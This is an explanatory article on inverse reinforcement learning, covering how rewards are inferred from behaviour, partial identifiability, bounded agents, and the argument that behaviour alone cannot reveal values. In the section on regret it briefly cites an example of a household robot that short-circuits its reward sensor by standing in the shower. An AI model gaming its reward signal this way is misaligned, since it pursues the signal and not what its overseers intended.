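# Can an agent's values be inferred from imperfect behaviour? Inverse reinforcement learning and bounded agents

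## How inverse reinforcement learning reads values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine learning methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns numerical scores to states and actions, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, which then formally represents what the agent values. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program.

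Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, were the first to pose the problem formally. They wanted to use it to learn a skill from someone who has it and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Economists have estimated people's preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the two fields have converged on much the same mathematics.

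Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but human behaviour often isn't. Someone who never goes to the gym may not care about fitness, or may care a lot but plan badly. Researchers disagree about whether IRL can distinguish between these explanations. Working through a small case in which IRL succeeds helps show why.

### A decision problem in miniature

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a person at the front desk of a gym who can buy a membership or go home. After buying a membership, the person can exercise or go home. After exercising, the person reaches a final stage where the only option is to enjoy the benefits. The states are the front desk, the gym floor and the time after the workout, and the actions are what the person can do in each. Buying has a reward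 of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits +30. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. Under exponential discounting, a reward *t* steps away has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.7. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the person expects from taking it now and then continuing in the usual way, and the simplest way to find it is to work backwards from the end:

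- Exercising: −16 + 0.7 × 30 = 5, against 0 for going home.
- Buying: −1 + 0.7 × 5 = 2.5, against 0 for going home.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. Here the best policy is to buy and then exercise. The states, actions, rewards, discount factor and transition probabilities (the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to each next state) together make up a Markov decision process. Someone doing IRL sees the person's states and actions and often knows the transition probabilities, but has to infer the rewards of −1, −16 and 30.

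### Three standard models of how rewards become choices

Inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour requires an assumption about how reward functions produce behaviour. This assumption is called the behavioural model, and it maps a reward function to the policy that an agent with that reward function would follow. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms rely on one of three behavioural models.

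The oldest is optimality. The agent always takes an action with the highest Q-value, so our gym-goer buys and exercises every single time.

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, better actions are likelier but not certain. The probability of action *a* in state *s* is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions available in that state and β sets how closely choices follow the Q-values. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows the behaviour approaches optimality. With β = 0.8, the person at the front desk buys about 88% of the time, and a person already on the gym floor exercises about 98% of the time.

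The third model is maximum causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions. The agent in this model maximises reward plus α times the entropy of its policy at each step. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann-rational policy, but uses "soft" Q-values that account for the agent's randomness at later steps. A Boltzmann-rational agent values the future as if it will act perfectly from the next step on. In the gym example, the Q-value of buying is 2.52 instead of 2.50 when α = 1/0.8, but the difference can be larger elsewhere. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several connections that is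 slightly faster if nothing goes wrong. An optimal agent may take the connections, while an agent with limited planning ability might prefer the direct train, where mistakes matter less. They argue that the model can be treated as an account of bounded rationality because the entropy term roughly captures this caution.

The traditions interpret the randomness in behaviour differently. In the Boltzmann-rational reading, the 12% of visits on which our person goes home are errors. Economists assume that the person chooses optimally every time but has private reasons, such as a sore knee, that change from day to day and that the observer cannot see. In the entropy reading, the person values varying their choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' model and the entropy model give identical Q-values and policies when their noise has the same scale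 and the private reasons follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel. No amount of data on states and actions can then distinguish the two models. This doesn't matter for predicting the next visit, but it does matter for inferring what the person values, because a lapse and a sore knee call for quite different conclusions about the days spent at home.

### Running a model backwards

Suppose an observer records many visits to the front desk and finds that the person buys on 88% of them and goes home on 12%. The odds are 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. Under the Boltzmann-rational model the log-odds of two actions equal β times the difference between their Q-values, because the sum in the denominator cancels. So

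β × [Q(buy) − Q(go home)] ≈ 2.

If a person chooses one option over another 88% of the time, the inferred difference between the options' Q-values depends on β. The difference is 0.5 if β is 4, 2.5 if β is 0.8, and 20 if β is 0.1. The same 88% therefore fits both a careful person with a slight preference and a careless person with a strong one. Even when β is known, choice frequencies reveal only the difference between the two Q-values, not the Q-values themselves.

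Getting from Q-values to rewards takes one more assumption. Economists typically treat the reward of one action in each state as known, and call it the anchor or normalising action. Let going home be the anchor, with a reward of 0, and let β be 0.8. Then Q(buy) = 2.5. On the gym floor the person exercises 98.2% of the time, which gives log-odds of 4 and a Q-value of 5 for exercising. The reward for buying is its Q-value minus the discounted future value, or 2.5 − 0.7 × 5 = −1, which matches the true reward.

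It did so because the anchor was right. Rawat and Rust call the choice of anchor "far from innocuous", and the gym example shows why. If going home were really worth 3, because the person has a comfortable sofa, the same frequencies would put the Q-values of buying and exercising at 5.5 and 8, and the inferred reward for buying would be −0.1. Both anchors fit the data perfectly.

Real problems have too many states for this kind of arithmetic, so algorithms work by trial and correction. In the standard algorithm for maximum causal entropy, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance and travel time of a route. The algorithm starts with a set of weights, solves for the policy they imply, and compares the policy's total for each feature with the real agent's. If drivers climbed fewer hills than the policy predicts, the algorithm lowers the weight on hills. It repeats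 these steps until the totals match. An early version, run on taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths held back for testing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

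### What stays open when the model is correct

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it to a set of candidates. Under all three standard models, the reward is only partially identifiable, even when the agent behaves exactly as the model assumes.

Part of the ambiguity is in the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. The model of an optimal agent has no β, and doubling the agent's rewards never changes its choices.

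The gym data established that exercising has a Q-value of 5, but that number combines the reward for the workout with the reward for the benefits afterwards, and the person never faces a choice between the two. Someone who hates exercise and does it for the results could have a workout reward of −16 followed by benefits of 30, which gives 5. Someone who loves exercise and feels nothing afterwards could have a workout reward of +5 followed by benefits of 0, which also gives 5. Their Q-values are the same at the front desk and on the gym floor, so they follow the same policy under every standard model, and an observer can't tell them apart from any number of visits.

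This is an instance of potential shaping, a change to the reward function that adds reward at one point and takes it back at another. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for the end of the episode, and replace the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the gym example, Φ is 30 for the state after the workout and 0 everywhere else. The reward for exercising becomes −16 + 0.7 × 30 = 5, and the reward for the benefits becomes 30 − 30 = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that this kind of shaping, like multiplication by a positive constant, never changes which policies are optimal. They also showed that any other change to the reward can change which policies are optimal, unless we make further assumptions about the environment.

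The freedom in the reward function arises because it has more unknowns than a policy can determine. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, a reward function that depends on state and action has |S| × |A| values. The choice probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so a policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers. This leaves one number per state undetermined, which is as many as it takes to specify a potential.

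Rawat and Rust point out an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. Under the maximum-entropy model with an entropy weight of 1, this reward function perfectly reproduces any observed behaviour. It is the true reward after a shaping change that uses the agent's own expectations of the future as the potential, but it only restates what the agent did. A perfect fit is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm has found what somebody wants.

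For noisy agents, Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy, or the same maximum-causal-entropy policy, if and only if they differ by potential shaping and by a redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that leaves the average unchanged. Optimal behaviour is compatible with many more reward functions. If a person always buys, an observer can infer that buying is best, but not how much better it is or how the person would rank the alternatives. Occasional lapses are informative because how often the person lapses depends on how much reward a lapse loses. Somewhat surprisingly, then, an agent that makes mistakes reveals more than one that makes none, but only if the observer knows what kind of mistakes it makes.

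### Why the ambiguity matters for some uses and not for others

For the noisy models, every reward function in the remaining set ranks all policies in the same order, as long as the environment and discount factor don't change. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is then harmless. A robot that maximises any reward function in the set also maximises the true one.

Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can lead to different behaviour when something changes. Suppose the two gym-goers become less patient and γ drops from 0.7 to 0.5. The workout is now worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 to the one who hates exercise, who goes home, but it is still worth 5 to the one who loves it. If an injury instead meant that exercise no longer brought any benefits, the one who hates it would quit and the other would carry on. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change to the discount factor, or to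 the way actions lead to outcomes, the reward functions that fit the original behaviour include pairs that are as different as their measure allows. That measure tracks how badly maximising one reward could serve the other. The result holds however small the change, though for the discount factor it excludes environments in which actions have no influence on what happens next. Because this is a worst-case result, it rules out a guarantee that a learned reward will carry over, but it doesn't show that the reward usually won't.

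The purpose of the reward function therefore matters a great deal. One use of IRL is imitation, which means reproducing or predicting what somebody does. Behavioural cloning imitates more directly, by fitting a policy to the data with supervised learning (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). IRL infers a reward function first, partly because a reward can describe a task more compactly than a list of what to do in each situation. For imitation, the reward need not be the true one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, and noted that it may never recover that function.

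The other use is preference learning, where the goal is to learn the reward function itself. Denmark's tax on new cars has hardly varied, so an economist who wants to know whether a lower tax would make Danes better off needs to know what drivers want, not only what they did under the old tax. An assistant acting on someone's behalf in new circumstances also needs to know what that person wants. In preference learning, confusing the person who hates exercise with the person who loves it is a failure, even if every prediction so far has been correct.

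Some cases fall in between. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged ant, then disabled two of its legs. A policy learned purely by imitation failed completely. The ant found a new way to crawl when it was retrained on a reward function recovered by a method that tries to remove the shaping term. The aim was still only to get the ant moving, but because its body had changed, the reward had to be closer to the true one.

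### Ways of being bounded

So far, the agent's only defect has been noise of a known form. A bounded agent is one whose choices are limited by short planning horizons, scarce computation, false beliefs or reliance on heuristics, and each limit changes how a reward function turns into behaviour.

Short planning is the easiest to write down. The agent counts rewards in full up to some number of steps ahead and ignores everything after that. At the front desk, a gym-goer who looks only one step ahead sees the payment and the workout but not the benefits, and goes home. On the gym floor, where the benefits are one step away, the same person exercises.

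Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward *t* steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where *k* is a constant. The weight falls steeply at first and slowly later on. Behavioural scientists have long argued that this describes people better than exponential discounting, in part because experimental subjects reverse their preferences as a reward draws near. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. Skalse and Abate designed the gym example to show one. With *k* = 1, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the front desk, which beats going home. One step later, the remaining plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

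A naive agent does not foresee that its preferences will shift in this way. It buys the membership intending to exercise, then goes home instead. A sophisticated agent foresees the shift and works out that it would pay 1 for a membership it wouldn't use, so it never buys one.

False beliefs appear in the model as wrong transition probabilities. A person who wrongly thinks that a workout pays off only half the time will value it, with γ = 0.7, at −16 + 0.7 × 15 = −5.5 and skip it. Most applied work rules this out by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. When the reward is clear, researchers can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis that takes winning as the goal and uses the players' serves to infer what they believe about their chances.

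A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. Satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough, is the classic example. "Never sign up for a subscription" is another, and a person who follows this rule does not calculate Q-values when offered one.

The table compares these agents. They all have the same rewards (−1, −16 and 30), and none makes mistakes apart from those caused by its named limitation.

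| Agent | At the front desk | On the gym floor |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting, γ = 0.7 | Buys | Exercises |
| Looks one step ahead | Goes home | Exercises |
| Hyperbolic, naive | Buys | Goes home |
| Hyperbolic, sophisticated | Goes home | Goes home |
| Believes that workouts pay off half the time | Goes home | Goes home |
| "Never sign up for a subscription" | Goes home | The rule does not apply |

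Four of the six agents turn down the gym membership. An observer who assumed they were optimal planners with exponential discounting would conclude that the gym is worth nothing to them, and would be wrong about all four. Watching them on the gym floor helps identify the agent who looks one step ahead. The sophisticated agent and the one with the false belief act alike both when offered the membership and on the gym floor, so watching them there does not help distinguish them from each other or from a person who has no use for a gym.

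The rows of the table differ in type. An agent's type here means its decision procedure, beliefs and limits, as distinct from its values. Game theorists have used the word more broadly since John Harsanyi's work on games of incomplete information in the 1960s. For them, a player's type covers everything the player privately knows, which normally includes the player's own payoffs. In that sense, asking whether behaviour reveals an agent's type would already include asking whether it reveals the agent's values. Separating type from values makes it possible to ask whether an observer can learn one without the other, or has to assume one to infer the other, as the tennis researchers did.

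Despite the size of the two literatures, Rawat and Rust, writing in August 2026, found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents, or on determining whether someone who settles for "good enough" does so because they cannot optimise or because they hold irrational beliefs.

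## The view that behaviour alone cannot reveal values

Every inference in the gym example started from a known behavioural model. Some researchers argue that no amount of watching could have revealed that model, and that without it the observer could learn nothing about the person's values.

In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He asked how one could use these to find any reasonable description of roughly what that person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes practical obstacles such as scarce data, but he thought it was still wide open. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued formally that the table alone cannot reveal what the person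 wants. A preprint of the same work, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), contains the proofs and several replies to critics.

### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a behavioural model they call the planner. The planner covers everything between values and action, including biases, false beliefs and limited foresight. Applying p to R gives the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that the policy picks a single action in each state and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. They also assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so watching the person further would add no information about what they will do.

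The observer has to split π back into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p makes the pair compatible. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Nobody thinks that people work like this, but the observer needs a reason from outside the behaviour to exclude such a planner. Behaviour restricts the planner only slightly, because any planner that would produce π under some reward function remains possible. It does restrict the combination of planner and reward function, so an observer who knows one can use the behaviour to narrow down the other.

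This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping or a change of scale, which do not change how policies rank. Here R could be anything, including the exact opposite of what the person values. Watching the person in more environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be, unless we add an assumption that connects the two.

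### How badly a guess can turn out

The ambiguity matters because acting on the wrong reward function can do substantial harm. The usual measure of harm is regret, the reward a policy gives up compared with the best policy for the true reward function. Suppose an assistant has studied someone's behaviour completely and now acts on their behalf in a new environment, where the same actions may have different effects. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any policy the assistant chooses has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

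The proof compares each reward function with its mirror image. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that policy π earns under R, and V*(R) for the most that any policy can earn. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of the total, so V(π, −R) = −V(π, R). The policy's regret under R and its regret under −R therefore add up to

[V*(R) − V(π, R)] + [V*(−R) + V(π, R)] = V*(R) + V*(−R).

The sum of the two regrets doesn't depend on the assistant's policy. It equals the gap between the best and worst totals possible under R. Two numbers can't both be smaller than half their sum, so at least one of the regrets is at least half the gap. Taking the R with the widest gap gives the theorem.

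For example, suppose the available plans are worth anything from −10 to +10 under R. A plan worth +10 has no regret if R is right and a regret of 20 if −R is right. A plan worth 0 has a regret of 10 either way, and no plan can guarantee less. Observing the person can't reduce this, because everything they do is compatible with both R and −R. The theorem limits what an assistant can guarantee. It allows for reward functions that no human has ever had, so it is not an estimate of how wrong a typical guess would be.

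Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already proved much the same thing about agents whose reward signal may be faulty, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. If every kind of fault is possible, the robot has no more reason to distrust the reward for showering than the reward for baking cakes. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) pointed out that an unknown planner distorts the evidence about values just as an unknown fault distorts the reward signal. The reviewer saw little novelty in the regret theorem and thought the paper's real contribution was its argument about simplicity.

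### Three readings of a smoker

That argument starts from three compatible pairs that exist for any behaviour. If someone smokes a cigarette every evening, most of us would consider two explanations: the person enjoys smoking enough to accept the risk, or the person wants to stop and gives in each time. Armstrong and Mindermann add these three pairs, which they call degenerate.

| Reading | Planner | Reward function | What would serve the smoker |
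|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit with no values | Does the same things whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing, because no outcome is better than any other |
| Perfect greed for whatever is done | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the smoker actually takes, 0 for any other | Protecting everything the smoker does, including the cigarette |
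| Perfect opposition to one's own values | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the smoker actually takes, 0 for any other | Getting the smoker to do anything else |

The readings apply to everything the smoker does. On the greedy reading, the smoker gets exactly what they want when they light up, when they cough, and when they throw the packet away and swear never to buy another. On the opposed reading, they hate all of these things, as well as eating breakfast and seeing their children.

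All three are built from the smoker's complete policy, so they perfectly predict what the smoker would do, even if cigarettes doubled in price or a doctor found a shadow on an X-ray, but they have completely different implications for what an assistant should do.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists also face endless theories that fit the same data, and they usually deal with the problem by preferring simpler ones, a rule called Occam's razor. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, Armstrong compares general relativity with a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as relativity predicts. Because the two theories make identical predictions, no experiment could separate them, and an engineer could use either one with the same results. But when accounts of a person's values make identical predictions, acting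 on one can still lead to a very different outcome from acting on another, so Occam's razor would have to select the right one.

To test whether it can, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a given programming language. Their argument that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as possible goes like this:

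1. Take the shortest program that produces any planner and reward function compatible with the smoker's behaviour.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now produces the smoker's policy.
3. Add a few lines that turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. For the habit, the lines are "ignore the reward and follow this policy" and "every reward is 0". For greed, they are "take the action with the highest reward" and "the reward is 1 if this policy would take the action, and 0 otherwise". For opposition, put a minus sign in front of both parts of the greedy pair.

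The added lines are the same no matter how complicated the smoker is. If the shortest program for everything the smoker might do were a billion characters long, the added lines might total a few hundred. No compatible pair, sensible or not, can be simpler than the degenerate ones by more than the length of the added lines.

A sensible reading of behaviour can also be flipped without changing the behaviour it predicts. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. Suppose the sensible reading is that the smoker wants to be healthy and is bad at resisting temptation. In the flipped reading, the smoker wants to be ill and has a planner that treats every wish as its opposite. The two readings differ by only two minus signs, so they are about equally complex, but an assistant that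 picked the wrong one would try to ruin the smoker's health.

Two readings that are "about equally" complex can still differ greatly in probability. In the usual way of turning complexity into probability, each extra bit of program halves the odds, so a reading that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. If the sensible reading were even slightly shorter than its negative, a strict preference for simplicity would choose it. But the proof only limits the difference in length and doesn't establish which reading is shorter, so we can't be sure that simplicity will favour the sensible one.

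### The part that remains a conjecture

The larger argument has the same gap. The proofs establish that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but the sensible pair could be too. Suppose the shortest program that generates a smoker's behaviour does so by specifying what the smoker wants and how the smoker thinks. The degenerate pairs would then be a few lines longer, because a program would have to build the sensible pair first and convert it, so Occam's razor would correctly pick the sensible pair.

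Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reading we would accept as reasonable is considerably more complex than the simplest one. They can't prove this because they have no formal definition of "reasonable", and they remark that anyone who had one would probably have solved the whole problem. They offer three arguments instead.

One argument is that human irrationality is intricate. In experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards an irrelevant number, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner has to specify how strong the effect is for them and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows that the reasonable planner-reward pair is complex, but a real person's policy is complex too, because any program that predicts what people will pay must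 already contain the size of the effect. The policy does not specify that the effect is a mistake.

Their second argument addresses that. Deciding what counts as a mistake involves choices that the behaviour doesn't settle, and people make those choices differently. They cite a 1984 comparison by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where common preferences violate a standard axiom of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can alter how people describe their own values. A division of somebody's behaviour into values and errors therefore contains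 information about whoever made it.

This seems to me to be where the conjecture gets most of its support, though the disagreements it draws on are fairly subtle.

No tradition they mention explains the smoker as someone who wants to be ill but keeps failing to become ill. Disagreement on smaller points suggests that we need extra information to infer the details of a person's values, but it is weaker evidence that we need it to infer the broad outline.

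The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call this indicative rather than a proof.

The version they submitted to NeurIPS went further and derived the conclusion as a theorem, assuming that something computed from the reasonable pair stays complex even for someone who already knows the policy. The peer reviewer who had questioned the regret theorem called this a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, then raised its score after reading the authors' explanation. Another reviewer complained that the paper was about human irrationality but contained no experiments with humans.

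### Changing the measure of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the degenerate pairs take millions of lines and the sensible pair takes one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by definition. They call a language reasonable if converting a compatible pair into a degenerate one, or flipping its signs, never adds more than a small constant to the program's length. They rely on intuition to judge how small the constant has to be.

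This comes close to assuming the result, but the assumption is mild for the languages that programmers use, where a short loop can find the action with the highest reward. The theorem would not apply to a language with a one-word command for "what this person really wants", but only because the language's designer had put the answer in. The size of the constant is a more serious worry. The sceptical NeurIPS reviewer noted that the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with the constant, and that the paper gave no upper limit.

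Another objection is that program length is the wrong measure, because a short program can be very slow. The greedy reading is slow because it has to compute the smoker's choice ten times to choose among ten actions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add running time, or its logarithm, to program length. The habit reading does as well as before, since it runs the policy only once. The greedy and opposed readings remain competitive only if the planner is allowed to inspect the reward function's code rather than only query it for values. The planner can then find the policy in the code and run it directly. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof.

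Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still admit mixtures, such as a smoker who acts purely from habit by day and is perfectly greedy by night. The authors suspect that similar tricks would defeat most other measures, but have no general theorem. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* presents an informal version of the argument. In his introduction to it, Rohin Shah wrote that the proof does not clearly extend to the techniques that machine learning engineers use to favour simple models, though he found it suggestive.

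### How people read one another

People routinely infer what others want and often agree about it, which needs explaining if behaviour alone can't reveal values. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to humans too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these beliefs about which reward functions are likely, and about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, normative assumptions. We would expect observers who share them to agree, whether or not the assumptions are correct.

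Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of normative assumptions: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that is a bad thing; moral values matter more than matters of taste; and a person's unconscious prejudices are not part of what they would ideally want. Some of these are so obvious that nobody would think of writing them down, and programmers may build them in without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors in their data. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that, in machine learning terms, an algorithm can't learn values from unlabelled behaviour. It needs at least some examples that a person has labelled, and the labels serve as normative assumptions.

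They also restate the impossibility result by noting that a planner and a reward function together contain more information than the policy they produce. Something must therefore be added to the policy to infer them, but this doesn't rule out a preference for simplicity as that addition, so the conjecture about complexity still matters.

*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* uses an auction to measure the information missing from behaviour. The auction's rules give bidders a reason to bid what an item is really worth to them. One bidder offers €40 for milk chocolate, which the auctioneer describes as sweet, and €30 for dark chocolate, which the auctioneer describes as sour. The bids rise by €10 if the auctioneer has just mentioned the number 60, and fall by €10 after a mention of 0. The bidder may prefer milk chocolate and suffer from anchoring, or may have no bias and get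 €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price close to a number they have just heard. Or the bidder may prefer dark chocolate, but the pleasant word "sweet" and the unpleasant word "sour" distort the bids. Armstrong lists six such combinations of preferences and biases, all of which produce the same bids. Picking one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids don't contain.

An experimenter might let the bidder choose which number the auctioneer announces. A bidder who enjoys matching the number should choose 0 and get the chocolate cheaply, while a bidder who knows about their own anchoring should choose their true valuation to cancel it out. But if the bidder chooses the true valuation, someone determined to deny the bias can still say that the bidder also enjoys naming their true valuation when asked. Armstrong argues that we find this far-fetched because we already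 assume that people want money and are fairly good at pursuing it. He accepts that these assumptions are true of people, but argues that somebody has to give them to the algorithm.

### Looking inside Alice

Armstrong and Mindermann end by sketching how one normative assumption might work. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob's affection, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, but calling makes sense under both.

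Now suppose that Alice is a computer program and we can read her code. In one version, the program estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below one half. The first Alice wants to win the money, and the second wants Bob to win it. This conclusion assumes that the steps by which an agent reaches a decision are evidence of what it values. The theorem doesn't rule out this assumption, because it is about something other than behaviour.

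Inferring Alice's values from her code only works if the variable named "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. If Alice were human, we would have to find the corresponding quantity in her brain and establish what it stands for. Even knowing the mechanism isn't always enough. Armstrong describes a simple agent whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a second button until the outsider flips it back. The switch may free the agent from a tiresome obligation, change what it enjoys, or override what it wants, as coercive brain surgery would. Nothing in the code supports one of these interpretations over the others. Alice's code is more informative because it contains something we recognise as an estimate of success.

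The authors admit that if Alice were real, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But they add that we would rely on many normative assumptions to interpret her behaviour.

### How much has to be assumed

Imitation does not need these assumptions. But Christiano observed that an algorithm that has to outperform a human expert must distinguish the parts of the expert's behaviour to keep from the parts to discard. Accuracy cannot be used to make this distinction, because a perfectly accurate model reproduces the expert's mistakes too. He wrote, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", and expected a good model of human error to be as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour.

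He also thought that simple error models were good enough in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally. He said the approach can work for tasks like driving from one place to another, but probably not for tasks like designing a city or running a company. He added that cognitive science might eventually show that the question of what people want is badly defined.

Readers of Armstrong's post pressed him on how many assumptions would be needed. One described picking up a knife in the kitchen that morning and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. On the opposed reading he wanted to be stabbed, and on the habit reading he didn't care, so the obvious judgement that he preferred not to be stabbed rules out both. The reader concluded that the need for assumptions is interesting but not a strong argument against IRL, since there are plenty of natural ones. Armstrong agreed that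 a few constraints eliminate the degenerate pairs. But he replied that a huge number of other wrong readings are also simpler than the right one, and that anyone who kept adding examples to eliminate them all would end up writing out the person's values by hand. He said he wanted to make IRL work, not abandon it. Neither had a way to calculate how many assumptions are enough, and the theorems don't provide one.

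Later work on less-than-rational agents still assumes something about how they choose. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They model the learner either as an agent whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, or as one whose behaviour gradually approaches that of a Boltzmann-rational agent. In each case they either prove guarantees for algorithms that infer the learner's reward function or show that such guarantees are impossible. The learner can make many mistakes at first, but the guarantees hold only if it improves in the way the model assumes.

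## The view that values can be recovered once the limitations are modelled

Many researchers accept that behaviour alone can't reveal values, but still think IRL can recover them. Observers of people can also draw on half a century of psychological research into how human decisions go wrong. An observer who builds these findings into the behavioural model no longer has to take seriously the possibility that a smoker hates everything they do.

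Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, make this case to engineers whose machines have to work with people. They want a model of human choice to predict accurately and to apply to situations that nobody has studied yet. Expected utility theory, in which people choose whatever has the highest average value to them, applies everywhere but is false. The list of biases that Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others began compiling in the 1970s is more accurate, but an engineer can't use it to predict which bias will dominate in a new setting.

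Ho and Griffiths think psychologists are closing this gap, partly with more data. In a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles, entrants had 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and models based on psychology tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. Researchers later collected people's choices on more than 10,000 pairs. With that much data, a neural network outperformed every existing theory, but a mixture of the classic theories matched its performance and reached it much faster. For gambles, at least, the classic theories seem to contain most of what a good behavioural model needs.

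Psychologists have also looked for a principle behind the biases. One proposal is resource rationality, the theory that people maximise expected utility while taking into account the time and effort that thinking takes. Armstrong and Mindermann expected a realistic planner to be complex because it would have to include many different errors. If many of those errors follow from one principle, the planner is simpler than they expected, and an observer can predict mistakes that nobody has listed. The principle makes a normative assumption, that people try to get what they value and are held back by the difficulty of thinking, but few people would object to it as a rough description.

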